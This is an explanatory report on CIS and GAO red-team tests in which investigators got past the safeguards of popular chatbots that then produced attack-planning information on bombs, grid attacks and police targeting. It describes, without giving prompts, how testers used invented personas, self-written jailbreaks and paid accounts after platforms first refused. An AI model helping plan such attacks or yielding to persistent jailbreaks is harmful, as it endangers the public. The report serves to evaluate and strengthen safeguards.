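# The Center for Internet Security's report on generative AI and the planning of physical attacks

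## Who wrote the report, and what do its terms mean?

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, published *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* on 2 March 2026. In it, CIS analysts described getting past the safeguards of three popular AI chatbots and obtaining detailed information on topics such as attacking critical infrastructure and targeting police. They judged it "highly likely" that people who mean harm will increasingly use such tools, and "unlikely" that the tools will become much safer while staying fully useful to everyone else.

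### A computer-security body that studies violence

For most of its history, CIS worked on computer security. It grew out of an August 2000 meeting at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a small group of business and government leaders discussed a wave of cyberattacks, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Celebrating 20 Years of Cybersecurity*. Security staff know it mainly for the CIS Controls, a prioritized list of defensive practices, and the CIS Benchmarks, recommended settings for particular software and devices. Much of its money comes from selling tools, memberships and security services, according to the Center for Internet Security's *About us* page.

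CIS also runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), through which US state, local, tribal and territorial governments share information about threats. Its members include cities, school districts, hospitals and police departments, and it sends them ransomware alerts and technical clues for spotting intrusions. Federal funding let them join for free for more than twenty years, but the Department of Homeland Security cancelled it in 2025 and CIS began charging for membership. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that membership had fallen from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by June 2026.

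CIS works on physical threats, such as bombs and attacks on power stations, because it believes that much violence and intimidation now starts online, and that monitoring online activity can therefore give warning of some physical attacks. It calls threats that combine the two "multidimensional threats". *CIS Publishes Ideas to Address Real-World Threats Nationwide Amid Rising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2024), which announced a set of recommendations for police and security professionals in June 2024, uses the term and gives examples ranging from cyberattacks on infrastructure to antisemitic attacks in Michigan and New York. On Election Day that November, US election offices received more than 100 bomb threats, most of them by email or other online means. Later that month, CIS launched a paid weekly briefing on both cyber and physical threats. In the launch announcement, *New Intelligence Subscription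 Informs Organizations of Multidimensional Threats* (2024), John Cohen, who directed CIS's Countering Hybrid Threats programme, said that CIS had "expanded our focus to include physical threats" and had by then worked on the problem with police and intelligence professionals for over two years.

The chatbot report belongs to this newer line of work. Two of CIS's multidimensional threat analysts, Sasha Elvenaes and Rian Davis, discuss the research in *Episode 191* of the organisation's podcast. CIS had used the method earlier, when its Cyber Threat Intelligence team tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to write election-themed phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). WaterISAC shared that project with water utilities in *MS-ISAC Report on How GenAI can be Coerced into a Malicious Response*.

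CIS addresses the 2026 report to law enforcement, public safety officials and critical infrastructure operators, and urges them to change how they assess, monitor and investigate threats. The report is more a warning to these practitioners than a laboratory study. Some of them are also CIS's customers, and Cybersecurity Dive notes that MS-ISAC now recruits members partly by offering coverage of physical as well as cyber threats. Such commercial interests are common in security research and do not count against any particular finding, but they make tests by organizations with nothing to sell more valuable.

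### How a chatbot answers, and what can stop it

ChatGPT, Claude and their rivals are generative AI platforms, which are public services that write text or make images in response to a prompt, meaning whatever the user types. Each platform runs on a language model, which is a very large set of numbers. A company sets those numbers by having computers predict the next fragment of text across a large body of writing, adjusting the numbers after each attempt to make the next prediction slightly better. To produce an answer, the model takes in the prompt and the conversation so far, calculates which fragments could plausibly come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many platforms also let the model search the web and use what it finds.

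A model can gather material scattered over many sources and organise it to answer one person's question, whereas a search engine returns a list of links. The process that produces its answers rewards plausible text, so an answer can be detailed and well organised but still wrong. CIS calls what the three platforms gave its analysts "detailed", but detail alone does not establish that a plan would work.

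Nothing in the process described so far marks some topics as forbidden. Companies add that afterwards, in three layers.

The first is training to refuse. After the initial training, people compare or grade the model's answers, or another AI system does so from written rules, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. If graders consistently prefer a polite "no" in response to a certain kind of request, the model becomes likely to refuse similar requests. Because it learns this tendency from examples, it can miss a harmful request that resembles none of them, or refuse a harmless one that resembles some of them. The second error is called over-refusal, and CIS has it in mind when it doubts that platforms can become much safer and stay fully useful.

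Filters make up the second layer. These programs, often AI models themselves, check the prompt or the answer and block or delete what they flag. Because filters are separate from the main model, a company can tighten or replace them without retraining the model.

The third layer is account monitoring. The company uses software to find suspicious patterns in what a user has asked over days or weeks, and sometimes has staff review them. It can then warn the user, suspend the account or, in some cases, go to the police. Monitoring often acts only after the model has answered, so a tester who gets a harmful answer has shown that refusal training and filters failed, but much less about whether anyone would have noticed later.

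The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes much the same defences. Its explainer, *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), lists human feedback, the filtering of users' instructions and separate AI systems that detect attacks, all measures that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had identified. When GAO later tested chatbots itself, in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), safeguards denied requests, removed information and suspended accounts. These responses correspond fairly closely to the three layers, although a user cannot always tell whether the model or a filter refused a request.

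### Jailbreak, uplift and open-weight model

A jailbreak is a way of getting around an AI system's safeguards, often by wording prompts strategically. CIS's definition is nearly identical. The term comes from phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions, but a user can jailbreak a chatbot just by typing, without altering any software. GAO's *Spotlight* explains that this is possible because generative AI cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one. An engineer who maintains an electrical substation and a saboteur who wants to wreck it may ask the same question in the same words, and the platform has little other information to tell them apart.

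A successful jailbreak shows what a platform can be made to produce by someone trying to get around its safeguards, which can differ widely from what it produces for someone who simply asks.

Uplift is what an AI system adds to what a person could have found or done without it, so it depends on the person and the other resources available. A retired army engineer may gain nothing from an answer that would save a novice a week. The same answer adds less for someone with a good library and a search engine than for someone with neither. The direct way to measure uplift is to give similar people the same task, let only some of them use the AI system, and compare how they do. A record of what a chatbot wrote is not enough to measure uplift, because it does not show how people would have done without the chatbot.

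Writers on this subject often mean different things by saying that AI "helps" attackers. CIS accepts that a determined person could probably have found the same information by traditional research. In the press release *CIS Report Warns* (2026), TJ Sayers, its senior director of threat intelligence, said that the technology is "not creating entirely new information" but makes information faster and easier to get. GAO makes a stronger claim, that generative AI empowers less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge, which they might never have filled alone. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a more sceptical article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, accepts that AI improves efficiency, accessibility and scale but finds limited evidence that it significantly enhances what terrorists are able to carry out. All three positions could be true together.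 Saving a would-be attacker ten hours of reading is uplift, but it makes an attack more likely only if the time needed for that reading would otherwise have been an obstacle.

An open-weight model is an AI model published as a file that anyone with enough computing power can run and change. "Weights" is the technical name for the numbers described above. Filters and account monitoring run on a company's own servers, so the file does not include them. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who has the file can alter it by training the model further. CIS tested platforms, where the company can correct a fault the day after someone reports it, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

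### "Highly likely", with "moderate confidence"

CIS writes its forecasts the way an intelligence agency does, and it uses some words more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. "Likelihood" means how probable an event is, and "confidence" means how good the evidence for that judgement is.

Two coins illustrate the difference between probability and confidence. Someone has tossed the first ten thousand times and got heads half the time, so we can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. The second is visibly bent and has never been tossed. The best guess may still be 50%, but a few dozen tosses could change it completely. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) similarly says that probability concerns whether a statement is true, while confidence concerns how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is.

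Agencies publish scales that tie each phrase for likelihood to a range of percentages, so that writer and reader understand the same thing by "likely". The American scale appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British ranges are approximate and have small gaps between them.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
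|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

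CIS does not say in its summary of the report or in the press release which scale it used. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* adopts the ODNI percentages and adds that "high" often replaces "very", which would put "highly likely" at 80–95%. Applying that scale here is a fairly safe inference, but still an inference, because the page describes the work of the Cyber Threat Intelligence team, and the analysts who discussed the chatbot research on the podcast have a different job title. The British scale, which contains the exact phrase "highly likely", gives almost the same range.

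The choice of scale matters more for the other forecast. On the American scale, "unlikely" means a 20% to 45% chance. If CIS used the word in that sense, its analysts saw that much chance that AI companies will make their safeguards significantly better and keep their products fully useful. A police chief would be right to read "unlikely" as "don't count on it" but wrong to read it as "it won't happen."

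"Moderate confidence" also has a published meaning at CIS. It means that the information is credibly sourced and plausible, but "not of sufficient quality or corroboration" for a higher rating. ODNI forbids US intelligence analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. CIS is not bound by this rule but follows it, putting the confidence rating in a separate sentence. However, that one rating covers both forecasts, which rest on different kinds of evidence. Testing three platforms provides some evidence about the state of safeguards, but little about how many criminals will adopt the tools, which would be better judged from cases of criminal use.

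ODNI also asks analysts to be clear about the timing and nature of what they predict. In its summary, CIS forecasts that threat actors will "increasingly" use generative AI, but gives no date or measure of the increase. The forecast would be correct whether there were a handful more cases than the year before or several thousand more.

In May 2026 CIS published a follow-up, *An Examination of AI-Enabled Threats to Event and Stadium Security* (2026), after another round of testing in February and March. The analysts again used the terms "highly likely" and "unlikely", and their confidence was still moderate.

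## What did CIS test, and what did it find?

Between August and December 2025, analysts at the Center for Internet Security (CIS) tried a jailbreak on three popular generative AI platforms. They also did open-source research (the study of publicly available material). CIS lists four topics on its summary page: attacking critical infrastructure (systems a society depends on, such as power, water and transport), constructing explosive devices, targeting law enforcement, and identifying weaknesses at the US border. All three platforms gave detailed information on every topic.

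CIS reports success in all twelve combinations of the three platforms and four topics. On its summary page it refers to "a jailbreak strategy", but in its press release it refers to "techniques". If one strategy worked everywhere, the platforms probably share a weakness, and someone who has learned to get past one may be able to get past the others. Needing a separate technique for each platform would be less troubling. Both descriptions could be accurate, since one strategy can cover many differently worded prompts. CIS also says that a person can bypass the safety features "using only cleverly worded prompts".

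It is harder to judge how much practical help the answers gave. On the summary page, CIS says the platforms provided "detailed information associated with each tested topic", which could mean anything from background reading to working instructions. In its press release three days later, CIS calls the same result "detailed guidance". It also changed "identifying" border vulnerabilities to "exploiting" them, but softened "attacking critical infrastructure" to "identifying weaknesses in essential services". Because the changes strengthen some claims and soften others, they look more like loose rewriting than exaggeration, but they make it unwise to rely on any single phrase.

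The design is adequate for testing whether a platform's safeguards reliably prevent this kind of help, because a single harmful answer shows that they don't. Such a test doesn't require a large sample, a comparison group or knowledge of how real attackers behave. In its covert test in spring 2026, GAO also got past the safeguards of every platform it tried. CIS's evidence is weaker for its conclusions about what the platforms' answers would mean for attackers.

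### Observations, comparisons and forecasts

The Center for Internet Security's press release lists four key findings, each with a headline and a supporting sentence. Only the headline "AI jailbreaks work across multiple platforms" is mainly an observation. The analysts saw jailbreaks work on three platforms in the last five months of 2025, so the headline's present tense slightly overstates what they observed.

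CIS says that "threat planning can be made easier for non-experts", which compares planning with and without the tools. Its analysts could see from the answers that the tools "organized, summarized, and clarified" information. But CIS adds that this information "previously required hours of specialized research", and to measure that saving, someone has to do the work both ways. The claim is also about non-experts, whereas the CIS analysts who typed the prompts knew what to ask for and could recognise a useful answer. A novice might get a string of refusals, or might accept an answer that an expert would see was wrong. A novice also has more to learn, and so might gain more than an analyst would.

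The chatbot test risks what the Center for Internet Security's guidance for its cyber threat intelligence team calls "mirror imaging", the error of assuming that an adversary thinks as the analyst does. The guidance offers "Red Hat Analysis" as a remedy, in which analysts imagine themselves in the adversary's position and work out how that person would see the problem. The test resembles this exercise, except that the analysts also acted the part. Their results are good evidence of what a platform will give a capable adversary, but weaker evidence of what it will give a clumsy one.

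CIS forecasts that criminals are "highly likely" to make increasing use of generative AI, though the headline above the forecast, "The threat environment is shifting quickly", sounds like a description of the present. The tests provide little evidence about whether this will happen. The open-source research might provide more if it turned up cases, but CIS does not say in the summary or the press release what that research covered. The forecast is plausible anyway, because so many other people use generative AI that it would be odd if criminals alone did not, but that argument does not depend on the tests.

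The headline "Traditional safeguards are not keeping pace" compares two speeds, but a single round of testing doesn't measure either. The supporting sentence is also a forecast, that safety filters are "unlikely to significantly improve without reducing functionality for legitimate users". Improvement without any loss of usefulness can be unlikely even if improvement itself is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance of companies making their safeguards significantly better, and a 40% chance that, if they do, their products stay fully useful. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, which counts as "unlikely" on the American scale. So a reader can accept the forecast and still think, contrary to the impression the headline gives, that platforms will probably become much harder to misuse, though somewhat less useful to legitimate users.

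CIS also left the test dates and the words "moderate confidence" out of the press release, though both are on the summary page. A journalist who read only the release would learn that CIS thinks growing criminal use is "highly likely", but not how good it thinks its evidence is.

In both texts, CIS says that people could probably have found the information by ordinary research. The summary page describes what the models provided as "likely accessible" by traditional methods, which suggests that the analysts judged availability from experience and did not trace every item to a public source. The press release describes "much of" it as "technically available", which allows for some that is not public, though CIS does not say whether there was any.

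TJ Sayers, the CIS threat intelligence director, says AI makes dangerous information "far more accessible and quickly actionable" and so lowers the barrier to planning harm "further than ever". CIS describes the advantage as retrieval that is "faster, easier, and more precise". Precision is harder to measure than speed, because a precise answer can mean a correct one or merely a specific one. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* questions how much such convenience helps an attacker.

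### Gaps in the published account

The summary page and press release omit several facts that an outsider would need to weigh the result. CIS calls the platforms "popular" and "well-known" but doesn't give their names or version numbers. It also doesn't report whether the analysts had free or paid accounts, or whether they let the models search the web, which could affect how current and specific the answers were. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test exactly or find out whether a company has since fixed the fault. The newest results were already about two months old when the summary page appeared.

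The number of attempts matters more. If a jailbreak fails nineteen times in twenty and an analyst makes 100 independent attempts on each of the twelve combinations of platform and topic, the chance that all 100 fail on a given combination is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance of at least one success on every combination is then about 93%. A jailbreak that works nine times in ten would probably produce the same twelve successes within a few attempts on each combination. CIS could truthfully report in both cases that all three platforms answered on every topic, but the safeguards would seriously hinder a would-be attacker in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The unreliable jailbreak would also produce many refused prompts that a company's monitoring software could detect. CIS mentions neither refusals nor suspended accounts.

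The report also mentions no check of the answers by a specialist, such as a bomb technician or an electrical engineer. An error that would ruin one kind of plan might not matter in another, so "detailed" answers could be much more dangerous on some of the four topics than on others. GAO named its four platforms (though not which gave which answer), recorded how their safeguards reacted, and asked experts whether the plans were viable.

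The test also lacked two comparisons. The analysts did not make the same requests without a jailbreak, which would have shown how much the safeguards normally block. CIS also did not give the same research tasks to a group of people with only a search engine, which is necessary to measure uplift.

The full paper may fill some of these gaps. CIS's web page for *An Examination of How Cyber Threat Actors Can Leverage Generative AI Platforms* (2024) describes the subject in three sentences, none of which mentions testing, yet WaterISAC told water utilities that the 2024 paper covers tests by CIS's Cyber Threat Intelligence team. The absence of a detail from a CIS summary page is therefore weak evidence that the paper omits it. CIS's cyber team usually explains its confidence levels and analytic techniques in the body of a product or near its end. If the physical-threat analysts do the same, the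 full paper on physical attacks should include these details.

Writers shortening a technical document drop platform names, version numbers and counts of attempts first, so the absence of these details doesn't show that CIS failed to record them. But if CIS had compared AI with a search engine and found that AI saved a lot of time, that result would have been the best possible evidence for the main claim in its press release, and CIS would have had little reason to leave it out. Much the same is true of expert checks. It is therefore fairly likely that the study had no comparison group. Whether the analysts counted their failures is unknown.

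CIS has dated the paper inconsistently. The summary page is dated 2 March 2026 and the press release 5 March, but in May CIS called the paper "a January 2026 case study". It has not explained the difference. WaterISAC was already passing on news of CIS's 2024 paper on 21 May of that year, more than a month before the 24 June date on CIS's public page. CIS may likewise have finished the chatbot paper in January, shared it with members or partners, and put it on the public site in March. This is a guess, but it fits with testing that ended in December. March is the month to cite for the public release.

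### Stadiums, the World Cup and a podcast

CIS was already testing again by the time the first paper had a public page. It published the follow-up shortly before the 2026 football World Cup in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

| | First paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Date of summary page | 2 March 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
| Testing and research | August to December 2025 | February to March 2026 |
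| Platforms | Three, unnamed | Three, unnamed |
| Subject | Critical infrastructure, explosive devices, law enforcement, US border | Stadiums, large events and nearby critical infrastructure in host cities |
| Result on summary page | Detailed information from all three platforms on every topic | "Highly specific information", with no breakdown by platform or topic |

The follow-up shows that the problem persisted into early 2026, and extends the finding to places where crowds gather. It cannot show whether safeguards had improved or worsened, because CIS does not say whether it used the same three platforms or the same jailbreak. The second summary page also does not repeat the statement that all three platforms answered on every topic, though that may have been true again. The new tests began in February, before the first paper's public release, so they were not a fair test of whether companies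 respond to published criticism.

CIS was probably right to leave its confidence at moderate. Its cyber team's guidance says that confidence depends on the number, variety and reliability of sources. A second round of testing by the same organisation adds to the number but little to the variety. In March, CIS doubted that platforms could become much safer while keeping their "full" functionality, and in May it changed "full" to "intended". That standard is easier to meet, because a chatbot can lose a few marginal uses and still do what its makers intended. Doubting that companies can meet even the easier standard makes the later forecast slightly bolder, although CIS may not have meant anything by the change.

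During the tournament, CIS analysts worked inside FIFA's security and intelligence centre. *Securing FIFA World Cup 2026 With a Collective Defense Approach*, CIS's case study of that work, lists the stadium paper among the resources CIS produced for event planners. It also gives examples of threats that CIS and its partners found, including an Islamic State newsletter urging lone attackers to strike, a faked video from a possibly Russian-aligned account, a website imitating a sponsor, and death threats against fans. None of the examples involves an attacker planning with a chatbot. This is only weak evidence that nobody did so, because the case study describes only a selection of threats, and conversations with a chatbot are private, unlike newsletters and social media posts.

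The Center for Internet Security's *5 Major Emerging Risks to Large-Scale Events* does not list chatbot-aided planning as a separate risk either. The five risks are drones, deepfakes (realistic fake video, audio or images), lone actors and small groups, weaknesses in digital ticketing, and sabotage of transport. CIS may see chatbots as a tool that could serve several of these threats rather than as a separate threat. However, CIS notes in the entry on lone actors that one common method of attack is popular partly because it takes little skill. A person who chooses such a method was probably not held back by a lack of information.

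By June 2026, Sasha Elvenaes and Rian Davis had discussed the research on the CIS podcast. CIS's episode notes list a topic absent from both summary pages, how "session persistence" can streamline research. The term means that a chatbot retains the earlier part of a conversation, so a user can build on one answer with the next question. This could plausibly save a planner time, and the analysts go on to compare chatbot conversations with traditional methods, but the explanation alone does not show how much time is saved.

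The analysts also discuss how organisations could use generative AI themselves to find out what an attacker could learn about them. CIS's further reading for the episode includes a news report about a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and who, according to police, had used ChatGPT in planning the attack.

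## What happened when Congress's auditors ran a similar test?

In spring 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and each produced an attack plan that GAO judged feasible. Its report is dated 16 October 2026 and became public on 18 November. GAO has no security products to sell, and it published more about its method than CIS did, so its test is a good check on CIS's main observation. However, the test was very small, with only one run on each platform.

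### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO to look into the malicious use of commercially available AI. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). GAO therefore started about three months before CIS's chatbot report had a public page. The two projects seem separate, although GAO could have read CIS's findings before it began testing.

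GAO selected the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran each platform once, ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported.

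GAO assigned the scenarios at random, so it could not give each platform the one it was likely to handle worst. But GAO tested only four of the eight possible pairings of platform and scenario. A platform that produced a plan in the grid scenario might not have produced one in the bomb scenario, or vice versa.

*US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes the investigators as "posing as ordinary users". Much of what is known about their method comes from *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by Markus Brinsa, a company founder who writes about chatbot failures. According to Brinsa, the investigators invented people with limited knowledge of AI and opened individual accounts in their names. They began with prewritten prompts from published research, which failed on all four platforms. They then bypassed the safeguards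 with prompts of their own. They started on free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits.

GAO also decided that its investigators would end a test once a platform had given potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. CIS has published no such limit.

### How GAO checked the plans

According to Brinsa, GAO used "viable" to mean that someone with the information could probably carry out a plan based on it. The definition doesn't cover whether the attack would succeed, which also depends on things like traffic, weather and the police.

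GAO asked its experts which parts of the plans it could safely validate. It then consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, looked for the suggested materials, and visited the suggested locations, but nobody built a device. Brinsa notes that GAO acknowledges it could not verify every step, because of the danger and the time needed.

The site visits turned up mistakes. One platform had put roads in the wrong place, and at another location the investigators found physical obstacles that would have hindered the attack, as Mascaro reported. GAO still judged both plans viable, which is defensible because anyone who visited the sites would notice such errors. An error in the technical instructions would do more to ruin a plan, but GAO was less able to find one because the only conclusive check would have been to follow the instructions. The bomb squad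 commander's opinion is the best substitute available.

GAO describes its results more strongly in the short "Fast Facts" at the top of its web page than in its longer summary of findings. The summary says the platforms produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", while "Fast Facts" says they "produced verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm". The platforms wrote plans, and GAO verified parts of them, so the summary is the better one to quote.

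### Four plans, each in under 12 hours

All four platforms produced information that GAO considered sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. GAO says that each platform gave details "such as" targets, locations, timing and methods, but its table of results shows that one platform suggested no timing and another suggested only a season.

GAO reports that the safeguards reacted in every test, but the investigators got past them each time. Brinsa writes that one company suspended the covert account only after testing had ended, and that parts of the chat history disappeared from two other platforms the following day. GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or faults caused those deletions. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster MS NOW, mentions only one platform that erased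 material.

The late suspension shows that at least one company was monitoring accounts closely enough to notice something. A real attacker would still have to gather materials and travel, so a suspension the next day could come in time to matter. But somebody would also have to tell the police, because the attacker would still have the plan.

GAO accepts that the information "wasn't new" but says the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The investigators measured only the hours. Nobody did the same task without AI, so the weeks or months presumably come from experts' estimates. The estimate may well be right, but the comparison is not a result of the test. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

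GAO hid the platforms' names by labelling them A to D at random, and it withheld its methods and the details of the models. Raw Story reports that it did so to avoid giving would-be attackers a roadmap. Withholding the methods seems right, since anyone can use a published jailbreak until the companies fix it. Naming the companies would have encouraged readers to rank them, and one run each, across two different scenarios, is too little evidence for a ranking. But without the names, customers and the legislators who asked for the study cannot tell whether one company's safeguards failed much sooner than another's.

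### The companies' replies

Each company sent GAO a written reply, and GAO printed them as appendices.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that people who try hard enough can extract harmful material from an AI system. According to Mascaro, the company wrote, "We take the finding seriously", but added that it could not verify what GAO had found. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. Both statements can be true, since a company may learn GAO's conclusion without receiving everything it would need to check it.

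Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that "we continue to improve our models". Nearly every published test of AI covers earlier models, because companies replace their models faster than auditors finish reports. GAO's result therefore may not describe Gemini in November, but only repeating the test on the newer models could show whether it does. GAO is best placed to repeat it because it kept its methods secret.

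OpenAI said it welcomed the chance to respond to the findings, "as well as the work that remains". It also gave the only figures to emerge from the replies. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses, apparently those from the test, and judged that three of them, just under 1%, fell short of its current policies. Brinsa objects that a review of individual answers can pass nearly all of them even when the conversation adds up to a plan. He is right that checking each answer is different from checking the whole conversation, and a person planning an attack needs the answers in combination.

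SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it "continues to work diligently" to improve safety with each release. According to Raw Story, it also pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account, and that it applies different moderation rules to such accounts. This limits the finding about Grok to those accounts but doesn't rebut it, because the safeguards are supposed to check paying customers' requests too.

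The companies objected that the test had no control group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. They are correct, and this counts against any claim about uplift, including GAO's "weeks or months". It doesn't affect the finding about safeguards, because the companies built their platforms to refuse such requests whether or not the answer is in a library. The platforms refused at first and then complied.

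All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, ABC News reported. Public accounts of the companies' letters give few specifics. On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it would place new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons, starting within weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). This was two weeks after the date on GAO's report, but it is unclear whether the test prompted the announcement.

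GAO heard these assurances and kept its conclusion. Kevin Walsh, who directs its audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told reporters that the companies had described the problem as an area of concern and continuing research. According to ABC News, he also said that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous" and that its misuse was a growing risk to the country. GAO makes much the same points in its report. The evidence doesn't fully support the word "current", because GAO tested in the spring and the companies say they have changed their products since. Nor did the test measure whether the risk is growing. But the companies have asked the public to take their improvements on trust, and GAO had no obligation to do so.

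### What four successes in four can prove

The true success rate could be well below 100% even though all four runs succeeded. If every run had the same chance of success, p, and no run affected any other, the chance of four successes in a row would be p⁴. That is about 66% if p is 90%, and about 24% if p is 70%, so even at 70%, four successes would be only mildly lucky.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of four successes in four runs is p⁴. That chance falls below 5%, the threshold statisticians commonly use, when p is below about 0.47. GAO's result therefore rules out a true success rate below about 47% with 95% confidence. It does not rule out 50%, because a team that failed in half of all such runs would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of succeeding in all four.

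The lower bound is even weaker for narrower questions. Only two runs used the bomb scenario, and both succeeded, which puts the lower bound at about 22%. Each platform was tested only once, so its lower bound is 5%, which provides almost no information about how often runs on that platform would succeed. GAO would have needed 29 successes in a row to put the lower bound at 90%.

Both assumptions may be wrong. The platforms have different safeguards, so their rates probably differ. If they do, the same reasoning shows only that the four rates multiplied together come to at least 5%. For example, three platforms could have a rate of 100% and the fourth a rate of 5%. The runs also may not have been independent. If the same investigators worked on all four platforms, they could have applied what they learned on the first to the others, and the later successes would then be weaker evidence than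 if the runs had been independent.

The definition of a run matters more than any of this. A run in GAO's test was up to 24 working hours of effort by investigators who meant to succeed and tried again when a platform refused. The 47% is therefore a lower bound on how often such people eventually succeed. It isn't an estimate of how often a chatbot answers a dangerous request, a rate that could be tiny.

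If each response independently had a 3 in 325 chance of falling short of policy, the rate in OpenAI's count, a user who collected 325 responses would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one that fell short. Responses within a conversation are not really independent, and one bad response is far less than a plan for an attack. Still, a company can truthfully report that 99% of its answers were acceptable even when an auditor correctly finds that persistent users nearly always get an unacceptable one.

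Testers who keep trying until they succeed learn what is possible, but much less about how often it happens. To measure frequency, researchers have to fix the requests in advance, submit each one to the platform a set number of times, and count both refusals and answers. Bot Mutiny also points out that GAO's summary leaves out how often ordinary users could get the same results.

A determined attacker, though, mostly needs success to be possible, so the useful measure is how much effort it takes. All four of GAO's runs succeeded in less than half of the 24 hours allowed, so the 47% bound applies to success within 12 hours. If a second 12 hours were as productive as the first, the chance of success within the full 24 would be at least 72%. The safeguards added some hours to the investigators' work, which would deter only a fairly impatient attacker.

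### GAO's test beside CIS's

The table sets GAO's design against what CIS has said publicly about its first round of testing.

| | CIS | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | August to December 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Platforms | Three, unnamed | Four, named but not matched to results |
| Subjects | Four, each tried on every platform | Two, one for each platform |
| Amount of effort | Not stated | One run per platform, with a limit of 24 working hours |
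| Time to success | Not stated | Under 12 hours on each platform |
| Refusals | Not mentioned | Recorded on every platform |
| Check of the answers | None mentioned | Experts, research and site visits, covering part of each plan |
| Comparison with people not using AI | None mentioned | None |
| Replies from the companies | None mentioned | Letters from all four |

Both CIS and GAO have now found that jailbreaks work across platforms. GAO tested four platforms and CIS tested three in its first round, so at least one of GAO's was not in that round. GAO's test also adds a second source of evidence, which CIS's own second round could not. A reader could reasonably move from moderate to high confidence in this one finding, at least for platforms as they stood in the spring.

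GAO's test gives much less support to CIS's claim about saving time. CIS said in its press release that the information had previously taken "hours" of specialised research, whereas GAO says the older method takes weeks or months. If CIS's figure were right for a whole plan, the investigators, who needed up to 12 hours, might have saved no time. CIS probably meant finding information on a topic, while GAO meant turning it into a complete plan. Neither measured how long the older method takes, so the size of the saving remains a matter of opinion.

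The people who ran GAO's test were professional investigators with working days to spend on it and experts to consult. Their invented users were supposed to know little about AI, but a persona affects only what the company can see of the account, so the test does not confirm that AI makes planning easier for non-experts. GAO needed outside specialists to judge the plans, which suggests that its investigators did not already know the answers. In that respect they may have been closer to novices, and they are a somewhat better stand-in for an untrained attacker than threat analysts who study violence for a living. They were still much more practised than most people at getting information out of an unwilling source.

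CIS tested more topics than GAO did. It reported success on targeting law enforcement and on weaknesses at the US border, neither of which GAO tested. CIS's own report is still the only evidence from either test on those two topics.

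## How often do chatbots help when asked plainly?

CIS and GAO worked around the platforms' safeguards, so their tests don't show how often a chatbot helps somebody who simply asks. Two other organisations put fixed questions to AI systems, without jailbreaks, and published their results in 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), working with CNN, tested ten popular chatbots and found that about three quarters of the answers gave practical help to a user who seemed to be planning violence. Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit, announced its own benchmark in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) and reported that about a third of the answers from 27 AI models gave an attacker usable help. The two studies asked different questions of different systems and set different standards for what counted as help, so the lower figure doesn't mean that chatbots became safer between them.

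### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old user

CCDH is a nonprofit that researches online harms and campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies. Among other things, it recommends that the EU apply its Digital Services Act to all chatbots, according to slides for a talk in May (Kaun, 2026). High rates of chatbot assistance help that campaign, so the scoring deserves a close look.

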